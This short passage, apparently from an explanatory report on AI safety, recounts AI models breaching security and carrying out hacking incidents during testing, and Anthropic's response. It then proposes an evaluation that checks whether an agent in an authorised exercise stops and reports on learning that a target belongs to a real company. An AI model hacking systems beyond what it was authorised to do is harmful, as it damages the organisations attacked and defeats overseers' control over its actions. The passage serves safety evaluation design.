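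In response to the incidents, Anthropic temporarily halted training, tightened security and made organisational changes, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Better isolation should prevent many such breaches, but it does not test whether a model would stop by itself. An evaluation could test this safely by giving the agent an authorised exercise against simulated targets, introducing evidence partway through that one target belongs to a real company, and measuring how often the agent stops and reports it.
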